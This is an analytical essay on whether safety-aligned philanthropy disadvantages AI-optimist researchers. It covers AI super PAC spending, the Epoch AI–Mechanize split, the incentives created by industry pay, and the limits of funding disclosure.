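*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, which includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

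Not all of the $79 million came from people who want less regulation. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. A nonprofit affiliated with Public First received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million in political gifts from the industry, but that total includes Anthropic, so it would be wrong to classify all of it as money for optimists.

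Very little of this spending is likely to reach researchers. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would use campaign donations and digital advertising to help friendly politicians and oppose others. This money is also an unreliable source of long-term support. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, and its donors may see no reason to replenish its funds before the next one.

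### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that gathers evidence on how fast AI is improving and what it may do to the economy. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, and it raised funds and advertised jobs on the main online forum for effective altruists.

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced a company, Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they said it would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise everything people do in their jobs, including long tasks with no clear measure of success. Their aim was "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. They expected this to bring explosive growth and vast abundance, and they estimated the potential market from the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. When someone asked Barnett whether this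 was ethical, he replied that a much wealthier society "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*.

The founders named six investors: Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. By one account, Abramovitch's main contribution was to convince the founders that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for their plans.

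The founders stated their views on catastrophe most clearly in an essay they published that November, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and complained that it lacks evidence for the claim in its title. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training AI with evolution, which left people with desires that don't always serve reproduction. Barnett and colleagues answered that evolution can only select among whole genomes, whereas training adjusts each connection in a model. They also argued that today's models misbehave in ways that resemble ordinary human failings, and that developers have made successive models safer by fixing problems as they found them.

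Barnett and colleagues accept that safety research is necessary and expect it to succeed, so most coders would call them optimists. A strict coder might want a probability estimate, since someone can reject the claim that everyone will die and still put the risk at 10% or 20%. The essay came seven months after they left Epoch, but Barnett had been open about his disagreements while he was there. Open Philanthropy's money had therefore helped pay at least one public critic of the case for catastrophe.

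Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, reacted by telling Besiroglu "You are a traitor", Fortune reported. People closer to the donors reacted more mildly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute expressed "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but was "sad to see this", according to the Arab Times. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for using its tests of AI models.

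Effective altruists then argued about what funders should learn from the episode. Some wanted organisations to hire people who shared their values, and others wanted funders to assess the whole organisation, not only its proposal. One asked whether a nonprofit whose views had changed should return its unspent money. An Epoch employee objected that a community would end up in an intellectual bubble if it took its forecasts only from committed safety advocates.

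A funder that followed the first suggestion would probably support fewer optimists. It could defend this as mission fit, because it had paid for expertise that the founders then used to speed up AI development. But most optimists don't start automation companies, and some people who are very worried about AI have gone to work for the companies building it. Asking applicants about their plans would address the problem more directly than asking how likely they think a catastrophe is.

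Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed. He wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he supported faster development. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence to AI, so he is optimistic about only the first of these dangers. He added that Epoch's staff held a range of views.

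No safety-aligned funder appears to have announced a cut to Epoch's funding because of Mechanize. In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so its funders probably had to decide on renewal within months of the split. An analyst could compare grants from before and after the split, but a smaller grant might only mean that Epoch had three fewer researchers to pay.

### Whether the other money is a substitute

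People who think optimists are not at a disadvantage can point to Mechanize. Its founders quickly found rich backers for a project that no safety-aligned funder would have wanted. Someone who hopes to stop advanced AI development has fewer funding options, because investors can't easily profit from stopping it. On this view, safety-aligned funders partly correct an imbalance that favors optimists, and critics who count only those funders' grants leave out most of the money available to optimists.

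Critics can answer that this money is a poor substitute for grants. Investors pay for products, and campaigns pay for advocacy. Neither has much reason to support a researcher who would spend three years examining whether the case for catastrophe is sound and might conclude that it is.

The sources of support for some of the best-known work of this kind mostly bear the critics out.

| Work | Main support | What the support was for |
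|---|---|---|
| Hanson on AI as ordinary software | Open Philanthropy and George Mason University | A grant for the project, on top of a professor's post |
| Forecasting Research Institute on why forecasters disagree about AI | Open Philanthropy | A grant for the project |
| Thorstad's criticism of existential risk claims | Oxford, largely with effective altruists' money, then Vanderbilt | Academic posts |
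| Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* | Princeton University | Academic posts |
| Turner's essay on arguments for AI risk | Google DeepMind | A researcher's salary |
| Barnett and colleagues' essay | Mechanize's investors | Building a company |

In these six cases, only Open Philanthropy made grants specifically to examine the question. Industry paid for two essays, but only by employing or investing in people who also wanted to write them. The table lists only finished work, so it can't show how much was never started.

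The critics' answer leaves out universities. A professor with a permanent post can spend years attacking the case for catastrophe without asking a donor for money, and Narayanan has done much of his work that way. But universities have few such posts, and teaching takes up much of a professor's time. Even Hanson, who was already a professor, needed part of his grant to free him from teaching.

Industry money more than replaces grants for an engineer who wants to build things, but it is close to useless for an independent researcher without a university post who wants to test the grant funders' premises.

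### One funder or all of them

A funder can be biased against optimists even if optimists do well overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety-aligned funder accepts 10% of optimists and 20% of equally good applicants who are worried about AI, while another donor accepts 20% of optimists and 10% of worried applicants. If everyone applies to both and the decisions are independent, each applicant has a 28% chance of getting money from at least one of them, so optimists have no overall disadvantage even though the first funder treats them unfairly.

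If the second donor accepted 10% of both groups, the optimists' chance of getting any money would fall to 19%, while everyone else's would stay at 28%. Evidence about Leading the Future or Mechanize can therefore help answer a complaint that optimists can't find support anywhere, but not one about how Coefficient Giving judges proposals. Similarly, an employer accused of discrimination can't defend itself by pointing out that its competitors are hiring.

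The overall comparison must also be between people who want to do the same kind of work. Averaging the incomes of all optimists would mix start-up founders with philosophers, and a few founders' fortunes could hide that the philosophers had nothing.

### How better pay thins the applicant pool

Industry pay can keep optimists from applying for grants at all, as well as drawing away those who already have them. In a simple model, a person applies only if:

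*g* + *m* ≥ *w*

Here *g* is what the grant pays in a year, *w* is the best salary the person could earn elsewhere, and *m* is how much pay they would give up to do the funder's kind of work. People who think that work could prevent a catastrophe will usually have a higher *m*.

Suppose 100 optimists and 900 other people could do the work, the grant pays $140,000 and companies offer $250,000. Only people willing to give up $110,000 will apply. If 15% of the optimists and 60% of the others are willing, the funder receives 15 applications from optimists and 540 from everyone else. Even if it accepts 20% of each group, optimists will be only 2.7% of its grantees, although they are 10% of the people who could do the work. If companies offered $180,000 instead, and 40% of the optimists and 80% of the others were willing to give up $40,000, the optimists' share would rise to 5.3%.

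The model also predicts that a rise in industry pay will reduce the optimists' share of grants even if the funder changes nothing. Their success rate may fall too. Companies make their best offers to the strongest researchers, so the optimists who still apply may have weaker proposals than the ones who left. An auditor who didn't measure proposal quality well could mistake the lower success rate for prejudice.

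Individuals don't always follow the model. Sevilla said he turned down opportunities at major AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. His *m* was evidently high, even though he doubted much of the case for catastrophe.

Comparing fields would test whether optimists are rare among grant applicants because they can earn more elsewhere, since AI companies hire many engineers but few historians or philosophers. If optimists were as rare among applicants in history and philosophy as in engineering, better pay elsewhere would probably not be the main reason.

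Optimists might also take industry jobs because they expect safety-aligned funders to reject them, or because those funders already have. In that case, bias would be causing the same departures that seem to explain grant patterns without it. Researchers could survey people who moved to industry and ask whether they had applied for grants first, what happened, and what salary would have persuaded them to stay. The founders of Mechanize would be worth including because they seem to have considered a nonprofit before they chose a company.

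### Looking bought

Industry money can also make an optimist less credible. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to back a candidate supported by an AI super PAC. A rival super PAC that wants tougher regulation paid for the poll, and voters may judge researchers differently from politicians. Still, a researcher who wants readers worried about AI to trust a study of its risks has good reason to refuse a company's money, which makes that money a poorer substitute for other funding.

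Readers who distrust an optimist because of who pays them should be equally wary of people paid by a safety donor. In both cases it helps to ask whether the person held the view before receiving the money, whether they would lose income by changing their mind, and whether they disclose who pays them.

Barnett held his view before Mechanize existed, and the founders published their essay on the company's own website. But they would probably lose a great deal if they decided that automating the economy was too dangerous. MIRI was also worried about AI before it had its present donors, and its funding is publicly known, but an employee who concluded that AI was safe would have trouble keeping the job.

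The incentives can differ in size. A founder's shares may become worth many times a nonprofit salary, so Barnett and his colleagues could have more at stake than a researcher at MIRI. But a researcher who depends on a few like-minded donors may have fewer options after changing their mind than an engineer with several job offers. Dismissing everyone with a financial interest would leave few experts on either side.

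### What outsiders can see

The public can see much more of the political money than of the rest.

| Source | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | Donors' names, amounts, dates and refunds | Some of the firms that receive the money, and the donors behind nonprofits |
| Start-up investment | Some investors, and sometimes the total raised | Each investor's share, and the founders whom investors turned down |
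| Company jobs | Some employees' names and job titles | Most salaries, and everyone who applied |
| Other philanthropists | Some grants and yearly totals | Most rejected applicants |

Even election filings are better at identifying donors than recipients. The Intercept found that Leading the Future's two main affiliates sent $38.7 million through new companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center complained that this hides which consultants and advertisers did the work, while Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The Federal Election Commission doesn't have enough members to rule on the complaint. If one of those companies paid an optimistic researcher to write a report, the researcher's name might never appear in the filings.

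Start-ups can disclose even less. Mechanize listed its investors without amounts, and Tech Newsday named a backer who is not on that list, Google's Jeff Dean. The company keeps its customers' names confidential. An analyst who added up only published sums would find nothing for Mechanize.
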